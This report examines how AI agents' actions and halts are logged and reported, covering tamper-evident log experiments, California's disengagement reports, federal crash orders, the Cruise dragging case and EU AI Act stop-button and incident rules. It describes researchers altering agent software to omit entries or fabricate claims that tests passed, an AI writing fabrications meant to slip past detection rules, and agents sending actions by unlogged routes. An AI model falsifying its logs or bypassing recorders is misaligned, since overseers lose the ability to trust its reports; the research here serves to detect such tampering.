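*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a law firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, passes verification, and lists three such emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which the agent does not control, lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account.

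Zhao also proves that better cryptography cannot solve the problem. An agent's log can show the same two approved emails whether the agent sent only those two or also sent a third without approval and left it out. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, but the firm's claim is true only in the first, so the auditor can never confirm it from the log alone. The same reasoning applies to a claim a company might well make after a halt, such as "the agent did nothing after 14:41".

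Disproving a claim is easier, because one authenticated email is enough if the record of approvals is complete and contains no approval for it.

Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay* in which a hash chain over an agent program's own log flagged none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the program flagged all 28. Dai and colleagues ran aider, a programming agent, on 14 tasks and altered the software around the model to write a false log as it worked. In 14 runs, the software left out the model's first reply. In the other 14, it added a made-up statement by the model that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified every time because the software calculated its hashes from the false entries.

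A separate process produced the outside log, recording all traffic between the software and the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. The researchers found the 14 omissions and 14 fabrications by comparing the two logs. The omissions appeared only in the outside log, and the fabrications appeared only in the agent's log.

This was the easiest of their tests, because they knew what they had falsified. In a harder one, they fixed the rules for the comparison before running three agents on a different company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. They also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to write fabrications that the rules would miss. It succeeded only by repeating genuine sentences from elsewhere in the log, which worked in all 35 attempts. After a one-line fix, nothing it tried in a second round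 succeeded. No run lasted more than seven minutes, so the method has not been tested on an agent that works for days.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for tamper-evident logs. One AI reader detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine logs. Another detected 85%, but only because it flagged logs so readily that it also flagged 42% of the genuine ones. Panels of three people detected 37% of the alterations.

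The outside log also revealed omissions that nobody had planted. When SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, ran on the third company's model, it failed to save 37 of the model's 412 tool calls. SWE-agent accepts only one call at a time and refuses calls with an argument it does not recognise. These two rules explain 35 of the missing calls, because SWE-agent tells the model about a refusal but records neither the refused call nor the refusal. Each refusal is a small override, so SWE-agent's own log left out the events that a record of overrides would need.

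### The last seconds before a hard kill

An abrupt kill gives the program no chance to finish its log, and the most recent events can go missing in several ways.

- Entries may still be in the program's memory, which *LogAct* (2026), a design for recoverable agents, notes is lost if the machine crashes.
- The program may have handed an entry to the operating system, which had not yet stored it on disk. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, explains that such an entry survives a killed process but may not survive a power cut.
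- The last line may be half-written and unreadable.
- A tool may have acted, with its reply still on the way.

In 395 unaltered logs from ordinary runs, Dai and colleagues found 14 cases in which the last piece of a run was missing after a time limit or a crash. Only 20 of the runs had reached the time limit.

Databases have long handled this problem with write-ahead logging, in which a program records each action before taking it. Joshi applies this rule to agents. The program logs any action with outside effects before starting it, and logs each result before showing it to the user. If the program is killed between the two entries, the log contains an action without a result, and on restart the program marks it "outcome unknown, check before repeating". *L3M* (2026), another agent design, also stores its records before the actions they authorise can begin, so that it can repair the state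 of a run after a kill at any point. For the flight-booking agent, the log would show a request to cancel the ticket and no reply, so staff would know to call the airline.

Write-ahead logging still depends on the program to describe the halt correctly. In three tests, Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in his own agent software. Each time, the software immediately recorded the command as aborted, but the command kept running and completed its work. A hash chain would have preserved the false entry without detecting the error.

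### Where to put the recorder

An outside recorder can keep working after the agent has stopped. Suppose every request to the airline passes through a gateway on a separate machine. The agent sends a cancellation at 14:41:06, the supervisor kills the agent a second later, and the airline's confirmation arrives at 14:41:08. The agent's log may contain nothing about the cancellation, while the gateway has both the request and the reply.

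A recorder that captures only the traffic with the model misses the end of the run. It captures each tool result when the software returns it to the model, but the software never returns the last result before a kill. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their recorder on the tool side covered part of it, but stored only whether a program had reported success or failure, not its output.

Recording on the tool side also helps when the software gives the model false results. In another experiment, the researchers made the software change failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the model-side log. The model-side recorder stored the false passes, but the tool-side recorder had stored the real results, which exposed all 11 cases. A deployer who wants to know what an agent had done by the time it stopped should therefore prioritize recording its exchanges with tools over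 its conversation with the model.

The agent must also be unable to bypass the recorder. Dai and colleagues blocked every network route except the one through their recorder, and no other connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. A deployer that lets an agent run arbitrary commands on an open network cannot assume that all traffic passes through the recorder. The recorder needs its own credentials, and preferably its own server, so that the agent cannot write to it and killing the agent does not also stop the recorder.

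The deployer usually runs the recorder, which leaves the question of who checks the deployer. The model provider may hold a useful second copy. For the 84 runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the outside log exactly. But for two other agents, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. Zhao suggests naming a second record-keeper for every type of important action in each deployment and routinely comparing the records. For a flight booking, the airline and the payment company already keep their own records.

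Each extra copy of the record is another place from which passport and card details can leak, so Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed to check a claim. An operator can also delete old details without breaking a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* calculates its hashes from short digests of the contents, not from the encrypted contents, so the operator can erase a traveller's details and still prove that the agent cancelled a ticket at 14:02.

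## Self-driving cars and the reporting of human takeovers, 2014 to 2026

For almost twelve years, companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report when a person took over from the software for safety reasons. This is the longest public trial of mandatory override reporting for an AI system. The state ended the requirement in April 2026, after the industry argued that takeovers were a poor measure of safety, and now asks for narrower reports of system failures and stranded cars.

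### What a disengagement report contained

California's testing rules took effect in September 2014. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, contains the reporting duty. It defined a "disengagement" as switching off the self-driving mode because of a detected failure in the technology, or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. In a car without a driver, the term meant switching off the technology to protect the car, its occupants or the public. The rules did not require a report when a driver took over to park at the end of a shift.

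Every company with a testing permit had to send the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a report by 1 January each year, covering the twelve months to the end of November. For each disengagement it gave:

- the type of road, or whether the car was in a parking facility
- whether the car could operate without a driver, and whether it was doing so
- who initiated the disengagement (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger)
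- what caused it, in language that a non-technical person could understand

The report also gave each car's monthly mileage in self-driving mode. The reporting requirement applied only to testing, not to a robotaxi service running under a deployment permit.

### The published figures

The DMV published the reports, and journalists soon began ranking companies by the miles they drove per disengagement.

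| Company and period | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2014 to November 2015 | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| Apple, July to November 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | 2,005 |
| Waymo, 2019 | 1,454,137 | 110 | 13,219 |
| Baidu, 2019 | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| Waymo, 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |

Google's self-driving project became Waymo, so the company's takeover rate apparently improved 24-fold in five years. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), which includes the 2020 figures, treats the data as one of the most reliable public sources on the technology's long-term progress.

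Comparisons between companies look much less reliable. According to *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023), companies' manual takeover rates between 2014 and 2018 ranged from 0.0002 to 3 per mile. The highest rate is 15,000 times the lowest, and differences in quality can't explain a gap that wide.

Much of the gap between companies' reported takeover rates came from differences in what they counted. Until June 2018, Apple counted every takeover and reported about three per mile. In July it began counting only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, and its rate fell to about one per 2,000 miles. Google had counted narrowly from the start. It replayed its drivers' takeovers in a simulator to judge which ones had been necessary for safety, and reported only those.

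### Why the counts misled

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the DMV describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies. Companies chose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, and did not have to report tests in simulators, on private roads or in other states.

A company could therefore lower its rate without improving its software, for example by testing on quiet suburban roads. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) puts both Waymo and Cruise, the robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, at around 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles between December 2017 and November 2019. But in an overlapping set of 128 collision reports, *Safety Challenges* attributes 46% to Cruise and 39% to Waymo and Google together, although Waymo had driven further.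 Cruise tested mostly in dense San Francisco traffic, so the collision figures do not show that its software was worse.

Trends within a single company can also be misleading. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the takeover rate may fall because drivers come to trust the car more, even if the system has not changed.

The monthly mileage allows anyone to calculate a disengagement rate for each car. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) therefore goes too far in making the common criticism that a reader cannot tell whether five disengagements occurred over 10 miles or 10,000. However, the mileage is not divided between motorways and city streets, so nobody can calculate a separate rate for each type of road.

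### What the reports still revealed

The descriptions of disengagements were more useful than the totals. Google attributed 119 of its first 341 disengagements to errors in perceiving the surroundings, 80 to other software problems, 55 to unwanted manoeuvres and 39 to hardware. A regulator or competitor could learn from that breakdown even if the total was too low. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog defended the reports as a way for the public to see the state of the technology, according to Automotive Testing Technology International, which also reported that only nine of the twenty companies required to file for 2017 gave specific data.

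The descriptions were seldom detailed enough to explain a failure. *Safety Case Templates* notes that the published data do not identify underlying causes, which an investigator with access to the car's logs could determine.

Takeovers also reveal dangers that crash statistics miss. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an earlier study that found only one accident for every 178 disengagements. For *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo simulated what would have happened if its test drivers had not intervened. Over 6.1 million miles, its cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and the simulations added 29, more than half of the total. The simulated count is less certain because it depends on Waymo's assumptions about how other people would have reacted.

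### What replaced the reports in 2026

In April 2025 the DMV proposed expanding the duty to report takeovers. Companies would have reported monthly and included any takeover that the test driver thought appropriate, regardless of what a simulation later predicted. The industry opposed this, and in December the DMV conceded. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* supported switching to reports of safety-relevant failures.

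California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* argues for dropping disengagement reports altogether. It says test drivers often take over for routine or precautionary reasons, so the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, which is broader than the rule's wording. If the regulator and the companies read the definition so differently, some of the confusion in the data came from poor drafting and was not an inevitable result of reporting overrides.

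The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026, and the new monthly reports on testing became mandatory 120 days later.

| Event | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test driver takes over | Annual report if safety or a detected failure required it | Monthly report if the driver was responding to a system failure |
| Driverless test car gets stuck in a traffic lane | Annual report if it met the definition of a disengagement | Monthly report if a person has to retrieve or drive it |
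| The same events in deployed vehicles | No disengagement report | Quarterly report |
| Hard braking during testing | No report | Monthly report above set thresholds |
| Miles driven in testing | Annual report, broken down by month | Monthly report |

A reportable system failure is a malfunction that prevents the software from driving reliably. The company must report it even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened, so it can no longer leave out failures on that basis, as Google had. Someone still has to judge whether the driver was responding to a malfunction or just being careful. A company must also report when it had no failures in a given month, which distinguishes a month without failures from one that the company didn't report.

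California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses the term "vehicle immobilization" for driverless cars. The report of an immobilization gives the time and place, how long the car was stopped and how it was moved. It also states whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on railway tracks, or was one of several from the same company stuck within 50 metres of each other.

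The new rules in the California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* also require a company to notify the owners of affected vehicles if the DMV suspends, revokes or restricts the company's deployment permit, and to give the reason. This requirement applies even if no one has been hurt, but it does not cover a robotaxi's passengers.

### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, ties its reports to crashes. Its Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021, covers self-driving cars as well as driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed under human supervision. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a crash if:

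- someone died or went to hospital
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag inflated
- a vehicle needed towing and a self-driving car was involved

The original order required a first report within one day, but the 2025 amendment removed that deadline (Mayer Brown, 2025). Less serious crashes of self-driving cars go into a report due by the middle of the following month.

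The order applies if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company is therefore not exempt from reporting if its software handed back control, or the driver took over, just before the impact. The time limit for reporting starts when the company receives word of the crash from any source, including a news story it has not verified. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

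NHTSA's crash reporting order does not require companies to report a takeover that prevents a crash, or a car that blocks a junction for an hour without hitting anything. Crash counts can also mislead because, as NHTSA warns, several companies may report the same crash with different details. The agency still plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*.

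### A recorder for every change of control

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, takes a third approach. It covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else, and it applies in Europe, Japan and other countries that have adopted it, but not in the United States. Each car needs a recorder that stores an entry whenever one of these things happens:

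- the driver activates the system
- the system switches off, with a code for whether the driver used the switch, the steering wheel, the brake or the accelerator
- the system asks the driver to take over, with a code for the reason, such as a planned motorway exit, an unplanned event or a failure
- the system starts an emergency manoeuvre, or begins to stop the car because the driver has not responded
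- the car detects a collision

Each entry has a date, a time to the nearest second and the software version. The recorder must survive a crash, remain readable without the car's main power supply and resist tampering. When its memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

Nobody has to send the log entries anywhere, and national law determines who may read them. Their main purpose is to establish whether the person or the software was driving at a given moment. They do not include the reason a driver took over, so they would be of little use for finding common faults across a fleet. California requires a more detailed recorder, which keeps at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, but companies do not have to preserve the same data after a takeover that prevents a collision.

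An AI agent's log could easily include entries like those in Regulation 157. The short list of reason codes would be particularly useful because it distinguishes a planned handover from a failure without anyone having to write an explanation.

### Cruise's incomplete account

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then began to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

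Cruise staff had seen the full footage by the next morning, but they did not mention the dragging when they met officials that day. The DMV said that the video it saw ended at the first stop and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings and nobody had pointed the dragging out. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

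Several authorities then acted against the company:

- The DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023.
- The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing companies and robotaxi passenger services, imposed a penalty of $112,500 in June 2024.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 for incomplete reports under the Standing General Order.
- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, when Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

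Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum next to the billions General Motors had spent on the company. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer run its driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

Cruise had a good record of the crash but gave a misleading account of it. A duty to log each stop would not have helped unless the authorities also received the log. The case also shows why a record should continue after the first stop, since a system that has apparently halted may start moving again. Companies must now update nine items in a federal report of a serious crash if they learn something new. One item covers the car's movement before the crash, but none specifically covers its movement afterwards, so companies would have to describe that in the free-text narrative.

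### Stalled robotaxis

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

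The stationary cars added to jams on streets where police and parking officers were already directing traffic by hand. San Francisco's mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day. Emergency officials told a city hearing in March 2026 that one dispatcher had waited almost an hour on Waymo's phone line for first responders.

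The existing reporting rules did not cover these incidents well. California's disengagement rule did not apply because the cars were in commercial service, and a stall without a crash did not trigger the federal order. The city needed a notice within minutes of a halt, listing which junctions were blocked and when the cars would move, and a report to a regulator months later could not have met that need.

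Waymo later gave its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests for help. California's 2026 rules, which the DMV had proposed before the power cut, also address part of the problem. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and direct their fleets to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. Both duties depend on the city contacting the company first.

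The new immobilization reports would probably miss many stalls of this kind, because they cover only cars that a person has to retrieve or drive, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes, receives an answer from remote staff and then drives on by itself does not qualify.

In a larger failure in China on 31 March 2026, about a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, some with passengers inside. Police blamed a system failure. In both cities, many cars stopped at the same time for the same reason, so one notice covering the whole fleet would have been more useful than a separate report for each car.

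### Whether reporting deters people from stopping the machine

The nuclear industry feared that counting manual reactor trips would make operators hesitate, and the same objection applies to any rule that requires a report of every stop. California's data allow a rough test. If reporting had made test drivers hesitate, their takeovers should have fallen faster than the disengagements initiated by the technology, because only a driver can choose to wait. *Areas of Improvement* cites research that instead found that automatic disengagements became rarer while the rate of manual ones stayed high.

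This evidence is fairly weak, since companies decided which takeovers to count and nobody knows how often drivers would have intervened without the reports. But it makes a large deterrent effect less likely. The pressure also fell mainly on the companies. The reports did not have to name the driver, and a driver who waited too long risked a crash. A company that wanted a better figure could more easily change its definition, as Apple did, than ask its drivers to take risks. The California trial therefore gives good reason to expect published counts to distort what companies count, but little reason to expect people to stop intervening.

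The result may not fully apply to AI agents. Test drivers were there to take over, but an employee supervising an agent may have a manager who wants the work finished. The employee is also seldom in physical danger if the agent continues. Confidential reporting could reduce the fear of blame. So could a recorder like the one in Regulation 157, which stores every override automatically and does not contribute to a public ranking.

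In cars without a human driver, the same pressure affects how companies set up the software. After the power cut, Waymo made its cars less likely to stop and ask for help, which was probably right at junctions where the lights were out. But having to report immobilizations also gives a company a reason to keep its cars moving when they should stop, which can be dangerous. Cruise's robotaxi dragged a woman because it started moving again after stopping. California partly guards against this by collecting collision reports as well as immobilization reports, since cars that stop too rarely should eventually have collisions.

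## The European AI Act on logs, stop buttons and serious incidents, 2021 to 2028

The European Union's AI Act has never required reports of human takeovers, which California collected for almost twelve years. Providers of high-risk AI systems must build in a way to stop them, but nobody has to report a stop unless the system seems dangerous or has seriously harmed someone.

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. An amendment in July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed most of the duties that would apply when an AI system is stopped.

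### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or ranking emergency patients by urgency. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that falls under the safety laws in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. The flight-booking agent is not high-risk.

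| Duty or power | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button, logs and notices for uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
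| Commission's power to have a general-purpose model withdrawn | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The European Parliament (2026) adopted the amendment's text on 16 June. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the official reasons: the technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late, as were the national arrangements for supervising and assessing systems, and these delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their providers significantly change the design.

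The duty to report serious incidents has been in force since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. A provider could therefore argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027.

### The power to stop a system

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI system to rank arriving patients by urgency. A nurse whose job includes overseeing the system sees it rank a man with chest pain as non-urgent, and stops it.

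Article 14 gives the nurse the means to do this. The provider must design a high-risk system so that its overseers can, as appropriate:

- decide not to use it in a particular situation
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The 2021 proposal already included the stop button, but the reference to a safe state was added later. The Act does not define the term. For the hospital, it would presumably mean that staff can still see who is waiting and continue ranking patients by hand.

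Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse who needs a manager's permission to press the button probably lacks that authority. Neither article specifies who may restart the system or what they must check first.

### What the log must contain

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The article gives purposes for the log and leaves the choice of events mostly to the provider. The log must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

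Remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, is the only use for which the Act sets a minimum list of log entries. These include the start and end time of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results. Even for this use, the end time would be recorded in the same way whether the operator had finished the search or someone had stopped it early.

Article 12 therefore does not expressly require anyone to log a stop, but the purposes it sets for logging still cover some stops. When a nurse halts a system over a dangerous ranking, the stop is highly relevant to identifying a risk, and a log that left it out would probably breach the article. The purposes much less clearly cover a stop for maintenance or an override that only moves one patient up the queue. But a long series of small overrides may be the earliest sign of a fault, and a provider that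 logs only dramatic stops could miss it.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose. Six months is short compared with the five years that high-frequency traders must keep their order records, and a patient may discover a missed diagnosis long after the six months have passed.

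### The unfinished logging standards

Two draft standards come closer to requiring a record of each stop. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that the European standards bodies circulated, lists a "user override event" as an example log entry and has a clause on logging triggered by human oversight. It also defines terms for when a person takes control of a system or hands it back. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists interventions by users or operators as one of three kinds of logging trigger, alongside routine operation and automated monitoring. When an operation fails, the log should cover any retries, the fallback, whether the user was notified, and the recovery.

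The ISO draft has organisations choose which events to log according to risk, so a provider could still leave out stops that it considered harmless. Organisations must identify what protection the log's integrity needs, but the draft lists checking the log for tampering only among the steps that logging "can" include. Its general requirements do not prescribe hash chains or an outside witness.

CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, is intended to show compliance with Article 12 and builds on the ISO text. It defines an event as any change of state, which is broad enough to include a halt. The definition also covers an expected change that does not happen, such as when someone presses the stop button and the system keeps running. Where a possible harm is irreversible, providers would have to arrange for logs to survive until someone could identify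 the harm and trace its cause, which could be far longer than six months.

Neither standard was final in June 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage, while its European counterpart had only entered public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the European edition of the ISO standard on 14 June 2027 and prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027. It adopted a related standard on quality management in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

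After a standard is published, the European Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, submits a reference to it for the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Only then do the authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the law. If the logging standards appear on time, about six months will remain before December 2027 for the review and for providers to adapt their systems. Late standards were a reason for the first postponement, so another delay would make the new date harder to keep.

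### Telling the provider and the authority

The hospital's next duty depends on why the nurse stopped the system. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. "Risk" here means a potential to harm health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose. The deployer must also inform, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which is the national body that enforces product safety rules.

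This duty is the Act's closest equivalent to a notice triggered by a stop. It applies even if nobody has been hurt, and it requires both suspension and notice. However, it applies only if the hospital judges that there is a risk. If staff decide that the chest-pain ranking was a one-off, they can restart the system without notifying anyone.

Article 72, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 72 AI Act*, requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, including data from deployers. It does not require them to ask for counts of stops and overrides, but a provider could request these from every hospital that uses its system. The counts would help it notice a fault that each hospital had dismissed as a one-off.

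The provider may then have to stop the system everywhere. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act's text with the changes marked, defines a "withdrawal" as keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Disabling a system that hospitals already use comes under "recall". Article 20 does not specify what the message to deployers must say or when it must be sent. It covers only suspected breaches, so a provider that switches off a compliant system to save money, or on a foreign government's orders,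 has no duty under this article to warn the hospitals using it.

### Serious incident reports

If somebody has been seriously harmed, Article 73 requires an incident report. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it causes any of these outcomes, even indirectly:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
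- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The 2021 proposal also covered incidents that "might have led" to such outcomes, but the final text dropped those words. A halt that prevents a death therefore does not trigger a report under Article 73, although the hospital may have to warn the provider and the authority under Article 26.

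A hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The provider must send its own report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days, counted from when it learned of the incident or, in some cases, from when the deployer did. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for an infrastructure disruption or for certain infringements that affect people in several countries. The provider can send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must immediately notify the Commission.

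After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes, but it does not have to wait for their permission. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists changes that could matter, including software updates, new configurations, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files. This limits a provider's natural response to a fault after a halt, which is to install a fix and restart.

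The restriction applies to the provider, and to deployers such as the hospital only if they cannot reach the provider. Hospital technicians could therefore restart the system, losing whatever it held in memory, before the provider had heard of the incident.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting serious AI incidents by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, with comments open until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latham & Watkins (2025), a law firm, expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December.

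### Who the hospital must tell

The table applies these rules to the hospital, assuming that they are all in force and that the ranking system is not a medical device.

| What happened | Who the hospital must tell | Who the provider must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody was harmed, and the stop had nothing to do with risk | Nobody | Nobody |
| Nobody was harmed, but the hospital has reason to think the system dangerous | The provider or distributor, and the authority | The authority, and also distributors and deployers if the system breaches the Act |
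| A wrong ranking seriously harmed a patient before the stop | The provider at once, then the importer or distributor and the authority | The authority, within 15 days, or 10 if the patient died |
| The stop delayed care, but nobody was seriously harmed | Usually nobody because of the delay alone | Usually nobody because of the delay alone |
| The stop delayed care, and the delay seriously harmed a patient | Unclear | Unclear |

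Harm from a wrong ranking is the easiest case. The draft guidance gives almost the same example, in which a system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk and a doctor misses a condition. Serious harm can include a longer hospital stay, so permanent injury is not required.

These duties do not require anyone to tell patients, or other departments that rely on the rankings, that the system has been halted, though health law or the hospital's own rules may. The ward that expects the most urgent patients first could learn of the stop only when those patients fail to arrive.

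If the system is a medical device, as many triage systems probably are, Article 73 requires a report only for breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries are reported under the EU's medical device law instead. That law covers incidents that might have led to death or serious deterioration in health, so a stop that narrowly prevented a death could require a report. The 2026 amendment may widen the difference between devices and other systems. It requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where product laws that protect people equally well can apply in place of the Act's requirements. The articles the Commission may limit include those on logs, stop buttons and the provider's duty to inform others.

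### When the stop itself does the damage

Suppose the nurse's stop leaves the department without rankings for two hours, and a patient with sepsis deteriorates in the queue. This is a serious incident only if the stop counts as "an incident or malfunctioning".

The draft guidance can be read either way on whether halting a system with a stop button counts as an incident. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a stop button that works as designed is not a deviation. But its examples of incidents and malfunctions include "temporary system downtime", with no exception for deliberate downtime.

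Whether the provider must report the incident may in many cases depend on why the system was stopped. The guidance treats an event as a cause, even an indirect one, if the harm would not have happened without it. If the nurse stopped the system because of a wrong ranking, the malfunction led to the stop, which caused the delay and then the injury, so the provider should probably report it. If the nurse stopped a properly working system by mistake, the provider probably does not need to report it, because the guidance excludes incidents caused by unexpected user errors.

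The hardest case is a remote switch-off for reasons unrelated to any fault, such as an unpaid bill or a government order. If someone is injured as a result, no malfunction caused the injury and no user error excludes it from reporting. Only the word "downtime" suggests that the provider has to report it.

The Commission could resolve this by stating in the final guidance that downtime includes deliberate stops. The concern that reporting deters people from stopping a system is weaker here than for a rule covering every halt, because a report would be due only after serious harm. An authority would also want to know if a hospital had no workable backup.

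The rule on critical infrastructure is unlikely to fill the gap. A disrupted emergency department could qualify as a serious disruption, but the disruption must also be irreversible. The guidance's examples include equipment that takes years to replace and patient records that nobody can restore. A two-hour outage would not qualify, but a hard kill that corrupted the hospital's records might. If the damage still seemed possibly irreversible after two days, the provider would have to send an initial report. The EU's cybersecurity law, NIS2, does not require the disruption to be irreversible. It can require a hospital to give an early warning within 24 hours of an incident that severely disrupts its services.

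### General-purpose models

The model inside an agent often comes from a company that has never dealt with the hospital or travel firm using the agent. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes these providers' duty to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

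The Act gives no number of days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 does. The Code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories send a first report within:

- two days of learning of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model
- ten days for a death
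- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

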